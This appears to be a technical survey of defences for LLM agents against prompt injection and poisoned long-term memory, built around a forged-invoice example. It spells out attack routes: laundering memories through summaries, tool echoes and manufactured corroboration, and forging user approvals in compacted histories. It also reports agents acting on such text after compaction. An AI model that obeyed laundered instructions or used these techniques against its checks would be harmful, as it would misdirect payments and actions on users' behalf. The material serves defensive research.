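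Kanniwadi and Myers proved that if a program passes their type checker, every attack on it is equivalent to one by a much weaker attacker, who can only supply values at endorsement steps and read the results of declassification steps. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those steps. The proof covers a small programming language and no language models, so at most it suggests how to structure the ordinary code around a model.

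### Restricting the answer to a few options

FIDES can accept an untrusted answer on the grounds that it is small. The planner asks the quarantined model a question and specifies the type of answer it wants, and constrained decoding prevents the model from producing anything else. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A bool is yes or no, an enum is one item from a fixed list, and a string is free text. The type becomes part of the label, so a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted public page has the label ((U, L), bool). A policy can let this answer influence a consequential action while refusing free text from the same page. The integrity label remains U, and the endorsement is an exception in the policy.

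An answer with *n* permitted values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. The registry size in the table is invented.

| Permitted answer | Number of values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three tasks | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| One of 500 accounts in the registry | 500 | 8.97 bits |
| Any four digits | 10,000 | 13.29 bits |
| Free text | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

If the planner asks for Acme's account as free text, the answer 9914 has the type string, so the policy refuses the payment. If the answer must be an account in the registry, the quarantined model cannot return 9914. A manipulated model could still return another supplier's account, so an outsider who is also a registered supplier could receive the payment.

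An outsider can also do harm by controlling a single bit. Suppose the planner asks whether the email shows that payment is due, and pays €4,800 if the answer is yes. Costa and colleagues accept Boolean answers because a Boolean is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, but an outsider can get a "yes" without planting any instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. An agent has to read data to make decisions, so the data can bias a decision without the agent mistaking it for a command. Capacity limits how many outcomes an outsider can choose between, but not how harmful each one is. A small type is therefore enough only when every permitted answer leads to an acceptable result, as when an agent sorts mail into folders.

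Small answers can also combine to convey a larger value. Lecture slides by Sabelfeld show this for confidentiality with an electronic wallet that reveals only whether its balance covers a given price. An attacker tries a large price, subtracts it from the balance if the purchase succeeds, and repeats with half the price. After *n* purchases, the attacker knows an *n*-bit balance exactly. By the same arithmetic, 14 yes-or-no answers can encode any four digits. The type lattice does not track the number of answers, because the join of bool and bool is still bool. An operator who relies on small types would also need to limit how many answers each source can contribute.

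Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need it, so their results do not show how well this kind of endorsement resists attacks.

### Checking the value against a record

Ordinary code can endorse a value by comparing it with a record that outsiders cannot edit. For the Acme invoice, the program might be:

```
account = ask_quarantined("Which account is it payable to?", email)
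record  = search_registry("Acme")
if account == record.account:
    pay(endorse(account), amount)
else:
    ask_purchasing(account, record)
```

The comparison fails for 9914 and succeeds for a genuine invoice that gives 2207. Jif, a research version of Java with security labels, has a similar construct called checked endorsement, which treats a value as trusted only after the value passes a test. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) defines the construct precisely.

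When the two numbers match, the program could just as well pay the registry's account directly, which needs no endorsement. The comparison is useful when they differ, because the program then refers the discrepancy to purchasing staff. An agent that always takes the account from the registry would pay 2207 even if Acme had changed banks and closed that account.

The check has to test the right property. A test of the account number's format or check digits would accept 9914, since the outsider's account is real. Comparing the number with the registry doesn't verify the amount, but if purchasing staff recorded an order for €4,800, code could compare the invoice with that order. As with any registry lookup, the supplier's name must come from the user, not the email.

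### Asking a language model to do the checking

Many values have no record to compare them with, so an operator might ask a language model whether the content looks genuine. Louck tested this with a judge that scored stored items from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. The system blocked an action if the score reached a threshold. The test used three models, 81 attacks with laundered content and 27 legitimate actions.

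| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100% |
| No judge, authority based on origin | 0% | 100% |

Only the threshold that blocked everything stopped every attack. In a larger test on eight models, the judge's performance depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 Chat flagged nothing, so blatant attacks succeeded 52% of the time, as they did without a defence. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped every attack and completed as many tasks as before. Some attackers who knew the defence wrote phrases such as "Finance-verified" into their text, and 12.9% of these attacks got past the judge across all eight models.

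Newer models may well be better at judging what to trust, but a forged notice that Acme has changed banks can be identical to a genuine one except for the account number.

A model's opinion is a much safer reason to lower trust than to raise it. If a model flags the invoice as suspicious, the software can send it to a person. If the outsider fools the model into finding nothing wrong, the invoice is still untrusted and has to pass the registry check.

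### Requiring two independent sources

Louck's own system raises trust by corroboration. Before a consequential action, it takes the value that matters most for security, such as the account to be paid, and follows these steps:

1. It looks for untrusted items among the memories the agent retrieved that push this value. If there are none, it allows the action.
2. It counts the independent trusted sources that support the value. If there are at least two, it allows the action.
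3. It looks for a fresh approval from the user for this exact action. If it finds one, it uses up the approval and allows the action.
4. Otherwise, it refuses.

Step 2 counts only sources that the system itself has recorded as trusted. If an outsider puts 9914 in an email, on three web pages and in a shared document, all five items are untrusted, so none of them counts as corroboration.

| Account proposed | Untrusted items that push it | Trusted sources that support it | Without user approval |
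|---|---|---|---|
| 9914, from the forged email | The email | None | Refused |
| 9914, from the email and several copies | All of them | None | Refused |
| A new Acme account, after purchasing staff and the bank have confirmed it | Acme's notice | Registry, bank | Allowed |
| 2207, printed on a genuine invoice | The invoice | Registry | Refused |

The last row follows from the algorithm as written, but the result is awkward. An invoice that prints Acme's correct account counts as an untrusted item favoring 2207, so the algorithm requires one more source besides the registry. The payment would go through if the invoice had omitted the account number. For suppliers already in the registry, a company would probably do better to accept one authoritative record and require corroboration only for changes.

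Counting sources does not show that they are independent. Louck requires the sources to have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. The system records an administrative domain for each source and counts sources in the same domain as one. Louck tested this with three models by letting the attacker control some of the trusted sources. When the system required two sources, no attacks succeeded if the attacker controlled one, and 67% succeeded if the attacker controlled two independent ones. If the two were in the same domain, 67% of attacks still succeeded under a plain count, but none did when the system counted them as one. When the system required three sources, no attacks succeeded with two independent sources compromised.

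These tests assume that the recorded domains are accurate and complete. Suppose a clerk in purchasing believes the forged email and enters 9914 in the registry. The registry and the bank are still in separate domains, but the registry entry now depends on the email. If the bank confirms only that the account exists, the system counts two sources for the outsider's number. Louck acknowledges that hidden shared dependencies are the main remaining risk and suggests recording where each source gets its data. But software cannot observe how a clerk learned an account number, so the company also needs a rule for its staff, such as calling the supplier on a phone number already on file before changing an account.

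Louck recommends requiring two sources for routine, reversible actions and three or more for large payments or changes to permissions. With a higher threshold, the user has to answer more questions. The system automatically allowed every legitimate action with two supporting sources when the threshold was two, and none when it was three. Louck notes that it is unknown how often two independent sources exist for ordinary business decisions.

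### Approval for one exact payment

The user can also supply the missing authority. A general "yes, go ahead" would be dangerous, because the agent could use it for something else. In Louck's design, an approval is a token that contains the tool, the value, the amount, the time and a random number that makes the token unique. The software runs the call only if it matches the token and the token is unused. If the user approves a payment of €4,800 to account 2207, an outsider cannot get the agent to change the account or pay twice.

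*PerMIT* (2026), another design for agents with long-term memory, makes approvals last longer. The user confirms an exact value for a particular tool, and the software stores the confirmation for as long as it keeps the local copy, so the user doesn't have to confirm the same account every month. But if the user approved account 9914 by mistake, the approval would also apply to later payments to that account. Values approved separately could also be combined in a payment that the user never saw as a whole, and the paper says that one of its main guarantees does not cover the safety of later combinations. Single-use approval is better for payments, while a lasting one may be reasonable for something like a meeting room.

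Binding an approval to an exact action does not ensure that the user has checked the action. For the Acme invoice, a request that reads "Pay Acme €4,800?" omits the account number, which is the only detail that is wrong. With labels, the software can add that the account ending in 9914 came from an external email and that the registry lists one ending in 2207. Ordinary software should write this text from the recorded labels, because a model that has read the email might repeat the outsider's explanation.

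In Louck's algorithm, the user's approval replaces corroboration instead of adding to it, so a user who believes the forged email can approve the payment even though the registry contradicts the email. The company could prevent this by requiring both the user's approval and a confirmed registry entry whenever a supplier's account changes.

Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests can cause confirmation fatigue and that attackers may talk users into approving, but report no measurements of either. Zhong and colleagues report how often a system would interrupt people with unnecessary confirmations, but not how carefully people would read them. Louck assumes that the attacker does not control the user's approval channel, and the 0% attack rates do not include users who approve a forged request. It is therefore uncertain how much protection approval adds in practice, even when the software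 enforces each approval perfectly.

This uncertainty is a reason for the agent to ask the user rarely. If code has already matched the account with the registry and the amount with an order, the agent can pay the invoice without asking. A request that appears only when an account has changed is more likely to get the user's attention, and it can go to someone in purchasing who can phone Acme.

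## Keeping labels in summaries and long-term memory

Many agents carry information from one session to the next. Some save facts and preferences in a long-term memory and search it when a new task begins. Others replace a long conversation with a summary and continue from that. In both cases a language model rewrites what it has read, and the new text often has no field for who wrote the original, so an outsider's claim can later look like information from the agent itself.

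### The false account number in a later session

Suppose the labels worked in October, and the software refused to pay the account ending in 9914. Before the session ended, the agent saved a note: "Acme sends invoices monthly, due in 30 days, account ending in 9914." In November the user starts a new session and types "pay the November invoice from Acme".

The user doesn't mention the note, but the memory software retrieves it because it concerns Acme and adds it to the planner's context. If the software treats the agent's memory as trusted, a payment to 9914 can now pass the check that stopped it in October, just as it could with a file saved in one run and read in the next. Even if Acme's November invoice is genuine and shows 2207, the planner would be comparing an email from outside with what looks like its own record.

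The note is also harder to judge than the forged email because it is a plain sentence in the agent's usual style, without a sender address that someone could check. The payment terms in it may have come from the user, but a single label for the whole note would mark them as untrusted too.

### Three ways to launder a memory

Louck describes three channels through which a stored item can gain authority that nobody gave it:

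- **Summarising.** The agent rewrites the outsider's text as its own note, as with Acme.
- **Trusted-tool echo.** An approved tool returns the outsider's text as its own output.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** The outsider plants the same claim in several places, so that the copies look like agreement.

A defence is malleable if these steps can raise the authority it gives an item. Louck orders labels by authority, untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted, which is the reverse of the order T ⊑ U used so far. If D(*x*) is the label that defence D gives to item *x*, and τ is any sequence of the three steps, then D is malleable if for some *x* and τ

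D(τ(*x*)) ⊐ D(*x*)

Defences that judge an item's content are vulnerable because rewriting changes that content. Other defences follow lineage, the recorded links from each item to the items it came from. These are vulnerable if rewriting can break a link or a trusted tool can supply a new one.

Louck's own system fixes an item's authority when the software first stores it, based on the channel it came through. The user's messages and trusted tools' output may support a consequential action. The agent's own notes may inform answers but not support actions, and untrusted items may not support actions either. A note based on the forged email inherits the email's label, however the agent words it. The note can then support an action only if independent trusted sources corroborate it or the user approves that exact action.

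This requires the software to identify what each note is based on. If it can't, every note the agent writes after opening an outside email becomes untrusted, and label creep spreads from the session into memory. Louck's main benchmark avoids this difficulty because the test software assigns each item's origin directly.

### What the theorems prove

Louck's three theorems apply to a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, searched for cases in which an untrusted item causes a consequential action without enough trusted sources or a fresh approval.

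| Theorem | Claim within the model | What the checker found |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A gate that decides from content, or from lineage that depends on content, is malleable and can allow a forbidden action | A sequence that does it: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act |
| T2 | Binding an item's origin when it is written is necessary | A violation when the model leaves out this step |
| T3 | Bound origins plus the two-source threshold are sufficient | No violation in any of 3,270 reachable states |

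T1 shows that an attack exists, not that it usually works. It relies on the model's assumption that any untrusted item can be paraphrased to pass the gate. Real content filters may still stop many attacks, as Claude Opus 4.1 did when Louck used it as a judge. T2 covers only the alternatives that the model represents. For example, an agent that reread the original email before every payment might not need the label on its note.

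T3 is the least surprising of the three. As Louck explains, the model's condition for running an action is the security condition itself, so the result holds by construction. The checker adds some assurance that no other step in the model bypasses the gate.

To go beyond three slots and two sessions, Louck had the checker start from every state that satisfies a chosen invariant and confirm that no single step breaks it. Louck argued by hand that the number of slots and sessions doesn't matter, and left a fully machine-checked version to future work. The formal model also doesn't include a language model, and it assumes that every label is correct on arrival. If the mail search had the wrong label, the three theorems would not apply to the Acme note.

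### The benchmark

Louck then tested eight language models from six companies, most of them released in 2025. The scenarios came from 12 areas, including finance, payroll and healthcare, and each ended in one of five kinds of consequential action, such as making a payment or sending data. Each model faced 24 direct attacks, in which the poisoned item was stored unchanged, and 24 attacks through each laundering channel.

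Without a defence, direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 74% for attacks using summaries, 68% for tool echoes and 61% for manufactured corroboration. The table compares the defences across all eight models.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks, average | Channels that defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | All three |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | All three |
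| Lineage | 0% | 47% | Summaries and tool echoes |
| Information-flow control, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% | All three |
| Louck's system | 0% | 0% | None |

Every defence allowed all legitimate actions that had enough trusted support. Louck's system and the lineage defence never automatically ran a legitimate action based only on untrusted data, while the other defences always did. With Louck's system, the user has to confirm such an action.

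The defences in this table are short authorisation rules that represent a class of system, not the original software. The content rule allows an action if any supporting item looks harmless or at least two items agree, and the lineage rule allows it if no clear link to an untrusted source remains. Laundering defeats these rules almost by definition, and the language models mainly determine how often the agent attempts the attacker's action. The 68% therefore measures how readily those models acted on poisoned memories, not how often a particular product would fail.

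Louck's other tests depend less on the researcher's own scenarios. When Louck reproduced four published attacks on agent memory, 38.2% of attempts succeeded without a defence, and none of 1,152 succeeded with Louck's system. Another test ran the system on top of Mem0, a widely used memory product that rewrites what it stores. The attack success rate fell from 50% to 0%, and the agent still completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, as many as without the defence. Mem0's rewriting did not affect the record of origins because Louck's software stored it separately.

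Time alone gives little protection against a poisoned note. Attacks on undefended agents still succeeded 51% to 61% of the time with up to eight unrelated sessions between the note and the task that used it.

### A baseline that trusts its own memory

The row for information-flow control is easy to misread because, according to Louck's appendix, this baseline covers a single session and assumes an uncompromised memory. Whatever it retrieves from memory therefore carries no untrusted label, so it authorises every poisoned value and its results are identical to those of an undefended agent.

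This warning is fair for agents that start each session by trusting their stored notes, but it doesn't show that every system like CaMeL or FIDES would fail. Stored items keep their labels in Costa and colleagues' formal model, so the Acme note would still be untrusted in November. But a developer who used CaMeL's tags within one request and then saved the result as plain text would have the problem Louck describes.

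The benchmark for Trojan Hippo, one of the four attacks Louck reproduced, tests a defence that carries labels through memory. The attack hides an instruction in an email that the agent stores, and the instruction takes effect when the user later raises a sensitive topic. The defence, a simple form of information-flow control, marks a session as untrusted once the agent reads outside data or retrieves a tainted memory, and then blocks outgoing messages. According to *PerMIT*, the benchmark's reported results show no successful attacks against this defence, but a usefulness score close to zero.

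*PerMIT* reports that in its own run of the benchmark, the same defence let through 4 of 40 attacks on one model, GLM-5, across two types of memory. The email search tool had marked the session untrusted in one part of the software, but the check on outgoing mail read a different part. The researchers could not establish that poisoned memories had caused those four messages. The bug still shows how a sound rule can fail when a tool doesn't update the label that the check reads.

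### Losing the source before any attack succeeds

A memory can lose the record of its source without causing immediate harm. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss and the harm separately. In its tests, an agent reads outside content in one task, saves a summary of it, and uses that summary in a later task. The laundering rate is the share of cases in which the summary presents outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. The attack success rate is the share in which the agent carries out the unauthorised action in the later task.

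On tasks derived from AgentDojo, with a small Qwen2.5 model writing the summaries, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 100% when the agent kept the raw text. Summarising made the attacks much less effective in that test, but it also removed nearly all evidence of where the text came from, with a laundering rate of 99.0%. The notes would still be there for a later task or a different model, so the low success rate alone does not show that the memory is safe. The accounts agent could ignore 9914 at first and act on it months later.

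Xu and colleagues' remedy is a layer of software around the memory that stores the source, trust level and history of changes separately from the text, along with risk labels and a mark for anything derived from outside. The summarising model can write any text, but it cannot change these fields. Each claim in a note gets no more authority than its least trusted source, so the payment terms and the account number in the Acme note can have different labels. Before a tool call, the software links the arguments to the memories that support them and compares the authority of those memories with the risk of the call. Purchases, for example, need support that the user has confirmed, unless the current request already authorises them.

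Parts of the system were also tested separately. The table lists attack success rates and the model that wrote the summaries.

| Version | Synthetic cases, Qwen2.5-3B | Synthetic cases, Llama 3 8B | AgentDojo cases, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary, no defence | 86.7% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary summary, then a filter that looks for signs of an outside source | 86.7% | 100% | 8.3% |
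| Summary that mentions its sources, with no filter or check | 96.7% | 100% | 21.9% |
| Summary that mentions its sources, then the filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full system | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Filtering after an ordinary summary made no difference because the summary had already lost the signs that the filter looks for. Mentioning the source in the text was not enough, since the model could read the mention and act anyway. Combining the two worked, although an attacker could still try to imitate a mention in the text. The full system relies on the stored fields instead.

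On the AgentDojo cases with a larger Qwen model, the full system scored 100% on legitimate actions and the undefended agent only 4.2%. Xu and colleagues say that this score measures whether confirmed, high-risk actions remain possible, not general task quality, so the 100% mainly shows that the check did not refuse those actions. The check can only refuse actions, so it could not have made the agent so much better at its job. Another limitation is that the summarising models were small and old by current standards, although a test with summaries from the larger Llama 3.3 70B gave a similar result.

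The protection works less well when stored fields are missing or wrong. With 20% of the source records missing, no attacks succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

### Compressed histories in coding agents

This can also happen without long-term memory. Coding agents often work for so long that the conversation no longer fits in the model's context, so the software around the model replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026), who works for the software security company Pixee, tested compaction in nine coding agents.

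Five of the agents give the summarising model the history as one long text, with a label before each message showing whether it came from the user or a tool. They don't remove or escape matching labels in files or web pages, so an outsider's text can appear to come from the user. The other four keep each message as a separate object and store its role in a separate field that outsiders cannot edit.

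Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in each agent's history and ran that agent's real summarising instructions and history format on three models. Each agent had 15 trials with the false approval and 15 without it.

| How the agent passes on its history | Agents | Summaries that recorded the approval as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| One text with written labels | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
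| One text with written labels | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| One text with written labels | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Separate messages with roles | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

No trial without the planted text produced a false approval. In the four agents that kept roles separate, the summary often included the outsider's words but attributed them to a document, so they did not gain the user's authority.

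In the most realistic test, Dabirsiaghi ran complete sessions in pi. The agent read an outsider's setup guide that contained a false approval, inspected the program the guide recommended, and refused to run it. After compaction, the user asked only what came next, and the agent ran the program in three of six sessions. In six matching sessions, the guide lacked the false approval. The agent did not run the program in five of these, but ran it before compaction in the sixth, so the model sometimes took the risk even without the false approval. All the programs were harmless and ran in isolated containers.

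In several of these sessions, the summary left out the agent's reasons for refusing. When Dabirsiaghi built histories that included a detailed security review, the reasons usually survived and the agent ran the program in only 1 of 50 trials. Agents that write down why they refused may therefore be safer after compaction, although this is much weaker protection than a label.

Dabirsiaghi recommends neutralising the written labels before the software builds the text. With no label in front of it, the same false approval entered pi's summaries as the user's own in 6% of cases instead of 87%. He also tested a check that runs after compaction and compares everything the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages, which the software still has. The check relabels what it can't match. At the recommended setting, it caught 77% of the false approvals and wrongly relabelled 2% of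 legitimate statements. Telling the summarising model to ignore planted commands stopped only 13% to 25%.

The samples are small, the legitimate statements came from only four sessions, and nobody has yet tried to write an approval that evades the check. Even so, the difference between the two groups of agents is hard to explain by chance. It also agrees with Xu and colleagues' result on filtering. A filter given only the finished summary has nothing to compare it with, whereas Dabirsiaghi's check can compare it with the user's original messages.

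### Confirming values as they leave memory

*PerMIT* keeps the untrusted parts of memory away from the planner. It stores the original text with a label for its source, and only a quarantined model can search the untrusted part. The planner receives a handle, which works like a variable name in FIDES. Summaries of untrusted text remain untrusted when saved.

For the November invoice, the planner would request Acme's account and receive a handle for 9914. When it passes the handle to the payment tool, a confirmation gate shows the exact value, its source (the October email) and the user's instruction. A person or a language model then accepts or rejects the value. Only what the user typed or confirmed counts as trusted, so the registry's 2207 would also need confirming the first time.

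Its creators prove two properties, and they used the proof assistant Lean to check the core of both by machine. Action integrity means that every argument of a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value accepted for that tool. Reasoning integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed input and the same random choices but possibly different untrusted memories:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

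DT consists of everything the gate displays and the decisions made there, and Beh is what the planner does. If the displays and decisions are the same, hidden memory cannot make the planner behave differently. An outsider can therefore influence the planner only through something that appears at the gate. The proofs assume correct source labels, stored text that nobody can alter, and an accurate display. They also assume that every accepted value is authorised, so both theorems still hold if a user accepts 9914.

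The system was tested on Trojan Hippo with four models. Usefulness is the harmonic mean of the agent's scores on seven kinds of ordinary task, so it is zero if the agent fails any one kind completely.

| Memory and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search of stored text, no defence | 0–80% | 54–99% |
| The same, with simple information-flow control | 0% | 0% |
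| *PerMIT*, accepting every request | 0–10% | 86–96% |
| *PerMIT*, with a user who always decides correctly | 0% | 86–96% |
| *PerMIT*, with the agent's own model at the gate | 0% | 79–90% |
| *PerMIT*, with a small Qwen model at the gate | 0% | 50–80% |

Much of the improvement came from how the system stores and searches memory, not from good decisions at the gate, because few attacks succeeded even when the gate accepted everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also resisted every attack without any defence. The zero attack success rates are encouraging, but they are only weak evidence that a model at the gate would catch a convincing forgery, and the researchers leave attacks designed to fool it to future work. The agent's own model rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests when used at the gate.

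### A quorum of endorsers

In *PerMIT*, users who share a memory can also share confirmations. Once enough separate users have endorsed an entry (ten in the main configuration), others can use it without confirming it themselves.

A rejection stops an entry's promotion and sends the dispute to a panel of up to 31 later users who need the entry. Twenty acceptances clear it, and twelve rejections remove it from the shared memory. If *q* is the chance that an honest reviewer recognises a poisoned entry, *N* the quorum and *f* the number of identities the attacker controls, the chance of promoting a poisoned entry in one attempt is at most

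(1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*) + *P*

where *P* is the chance that the panel wrongly clears it. With *q* = 0.6, *N* = 10 and *f* = 2, the first term is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, and *P* is about 0.83% if one of the attacker's identities gets onto the panel. A larger quorum reduces only the first term, so beyond this point better reviewers help much more than additional ones.

In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing confirmations saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. Up to 90 agents also built a shared memory for telephone support tasks, and none of 12 planted entries reached the promoted level. With two of the three models tested, new agents did clearly better on unfamiliar tasks when they had access to that memory.

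The bound assumes that the attacker can obtain only a few identities and that each reviewer has a reasonable chance of noticing the problem, whatever the others decided. Simulations in which reviewers' mistakes were correlated gave higher risks. With an entry like Acme's account number, ten clerks who have all received the same forged notice are likely to make the same mistake. A quorum is better suited to general advice, such as how to reset a router, than to a fact the company already has in an authoritative record.

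### What each remedy stores and what it costs

The table sets the remedies side by side. Each team measured costs in its own way, so the last column doesn't rank them.

| Remedy | What it stores | When it sets the label | Measured cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louck | The origin of each item and what it may do | When the software stores the item | None for actions with two trusted sources; others based on untrusted data need the user's approval |
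| Xu and colleagues | Source, trust level and history for each memory | When the software stores the memory | None with complete records; 18.6% of legitimate actions failed with 20% of source records missing |
| *PerMIT* | Original text with its source, and each confirmed value and tool | When a tool returns the text | 9–14% of harmless requests rejected with the agent's own model at the gate |
| Separate messages with roles, as in Codex | The role of each message | Before the model summarises | Not measured |
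| Dabirsiaghi's check | The user's original messages | After the model summarises | 2% of legitimate statements relabelled |

The evidence favours setting the label before a model rewrites the text and storing it where the model cannot edit it. Dabirsiaghi's check is useful for an agent that already compresses its history into plain text, but it missed nearly a quarter of the false approvals. Roles alone are too coarse for the accounts agent, whose labels also need to list everyone who could have written each message.

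An agent can apply all of these remedies and still remember outside information. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes permission to store something from its authority to influence a later decision. The accounts agent can remember that an email gave Acme's account as 9914, provided that the memory cannot set the account in a payment. The memory may even help purchasing staff recognise the next forgery.

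Repairing a memory is harder than labelling it. If the company discovers the fraud in December, deleting the October email will not remove the agent's note, a summary based on that note, or someone's confirmation of 9914. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair such derived items, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. Software that stores links from each note to its sources can at least list what to examine.

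## Security and task completion in tests

Tests of provenance tracking measure both how many attacks succeed and how much of the user's work the agent still completes, because an agent that refuses every tool call is safe from prompt injection but useless. Many teams use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues published in 2024, before the two worked on CaMeL.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

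Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on a version of AgentDojo with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. A user task is an ordinary request, such as asking the agent to check a Paris hotel's reviews and book four nights if its rating is above 4. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to invite someone to the company's Slack.

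For an attack test, the software pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment and plants the attacker's text in data that the agent is likely to read. After the agent finishes, one function checks whether it met the user's goal and another checks whether it met the attacker's. An agent can meet both, for example by booking the hotel and sending the invitation. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent meets the attacker's goal. To measure task completion, the researchers also ran the user tasks without an attack.

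The tests used an attack called Tool Knowledge, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and writes out the calls the agent should make. It is a version of the attack that had worked best against GPT-4o on AgentDojo's public leaderboard. Its wording is fixed in advance, so it does not change in response to the defence.

### FIDES in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested three planners with GPT-4o. The basic planner puts every tool result into the history. The variable-only planner hides untrusted results and can never open them. FIDES also hides them, but it can open them or question a quarantined model about them. A fourth defence, Tool Filter, has the model discard every tool the task doesn't need at the start, and it doesn't track labels. The table gives AgentDojo's count of successful attacks, with the researchers' corrected count in brackets.

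| Planner | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 160 (152) | 20 (0) |
| Tool Filter | 25 (20) | – |
| Variables only | 12 (0) | 14 (0) |
| FIDES | 23 (21) | 3 (0) |

The paper describes almost all attacks on the basic planner as succeeding, which seems too strong. Slack has 21 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, making 105 pairs, and the attack succeeded in 60 of them. The 21 successes against FIDES without checks are easier to interpret, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and then following instructions it found there.

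The corrections matter because they turn small numbers into zeros. The researchers removed three kinds of case:

- **Blocked calls.** AgentDojo counted some attacks as successful because the agent had requested a tool, although the policy then refused the call.
- **Permitted actions.** One attack in the travel environment creates a calendar event with no participants. The policy allows this because it leaks nothing.
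- **Changed text.** Another attack makes the agent tell the user that a certain hotel is gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES does not try to prevent this, because the text changes neither the tool calls nor who receives private data.

Removing the blocked calls is clearly right. In the other two cases, the attacker got what the injection task asked for, but the researchers excluded the result because their policy permits it. The zero therefore means no attack broke the policy, not that every attack failed. A user who books a hotel on a planted recommendation has still been misled, although FIDES keeps the untrusted label on that text and an application could show that label.

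The table shows the share of user tasks each planner completed with checks on and no attack. The last row is the simple average of the four environments.

| Environment | Basic, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
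| Average | 41.9% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

FIDES did better than the basic planner everywhere except in travel. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so the basic planner could read hotel reviews directly and still make the booking. FIDES hid the reviews in variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, handled them much better and reduced the gap in travel from 32 percentage points to 7. It also raised FIDES's average advantage from 8 points to 16.

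GPT-4o's travel score may also be partly due to luck. The researchers classify every travel task as requiring some model to read untrusted text. The variable-only planner cannot do that, yet with GPT-4o it completed 44% of the travel tasks, slightly more than FIDES. Some of these successes were guesses. For example, the planner recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings. With o1, the same planner completed 4%. AgentDojo checks only the outcome, so a low score on these tasks is hard to distinguish from guessing.

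An agent with no checks completed about 84% of tasks on average with either model, 34 points more than FIDES with checks with GPT-4o and 23 points more with o1. The gap shrinks when someone is attacking, because planted instructions divert the unprotected agent from the user's request. With GPT-4o on Slack, the unprotected agent's completion rate fell from 93.3% to 67.6% under attack, while that of FIDES with checks fell from 47.6% to 41.9%.

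### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argued in February 2026 that this comparison is unfair to label tracking. An agent without label tracking may complete 84% of its tasks, but few companies would let it make payments unsupervised. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read. The researchers therefore measure autonomy, which is how much an agent can do before a person must step in.

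Suppose the agent makes the sequence of calls τᵢ on task *i*, and *v*(τᵢ) is the number of those calls that fail the policy check and need a person's approval. With *n* tasks and at most *k* approvals allowed for each, the task completion rate is

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes alone, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with as many approvals as it wants. A second measure, the HITL load (for "human in the loop"), adds up the approvals over all completed tasks:

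HITL load = ∑ *v*(τᵢ), taken over every completed task *i*

Earlier studies in effect compared the protected agent's TCR@0 with the unprotected agent's TCR@∞. Under the new measures, an agent without labels needs approval for every consequential action, because it has no basis for exempting any. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | TCR@∞ | TCR@0 | HITL load |
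|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

If the benchmark had the same 97 tasks as the FIDES tests, the basic agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, and Prudentia one for every eleven. Most of the improvement comes from a planner that considers the policies when choosing its steps, and a modest part comes from labels alone.

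Prudentia's advantage over FIDES seems to require a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks on its own than FIDES did (42.5% against 50.3%) and needed three times as many approvals. With o3-mini and o4-mini, it did better than FIDES on both measures, but by a smaller margin than with GPT-5.

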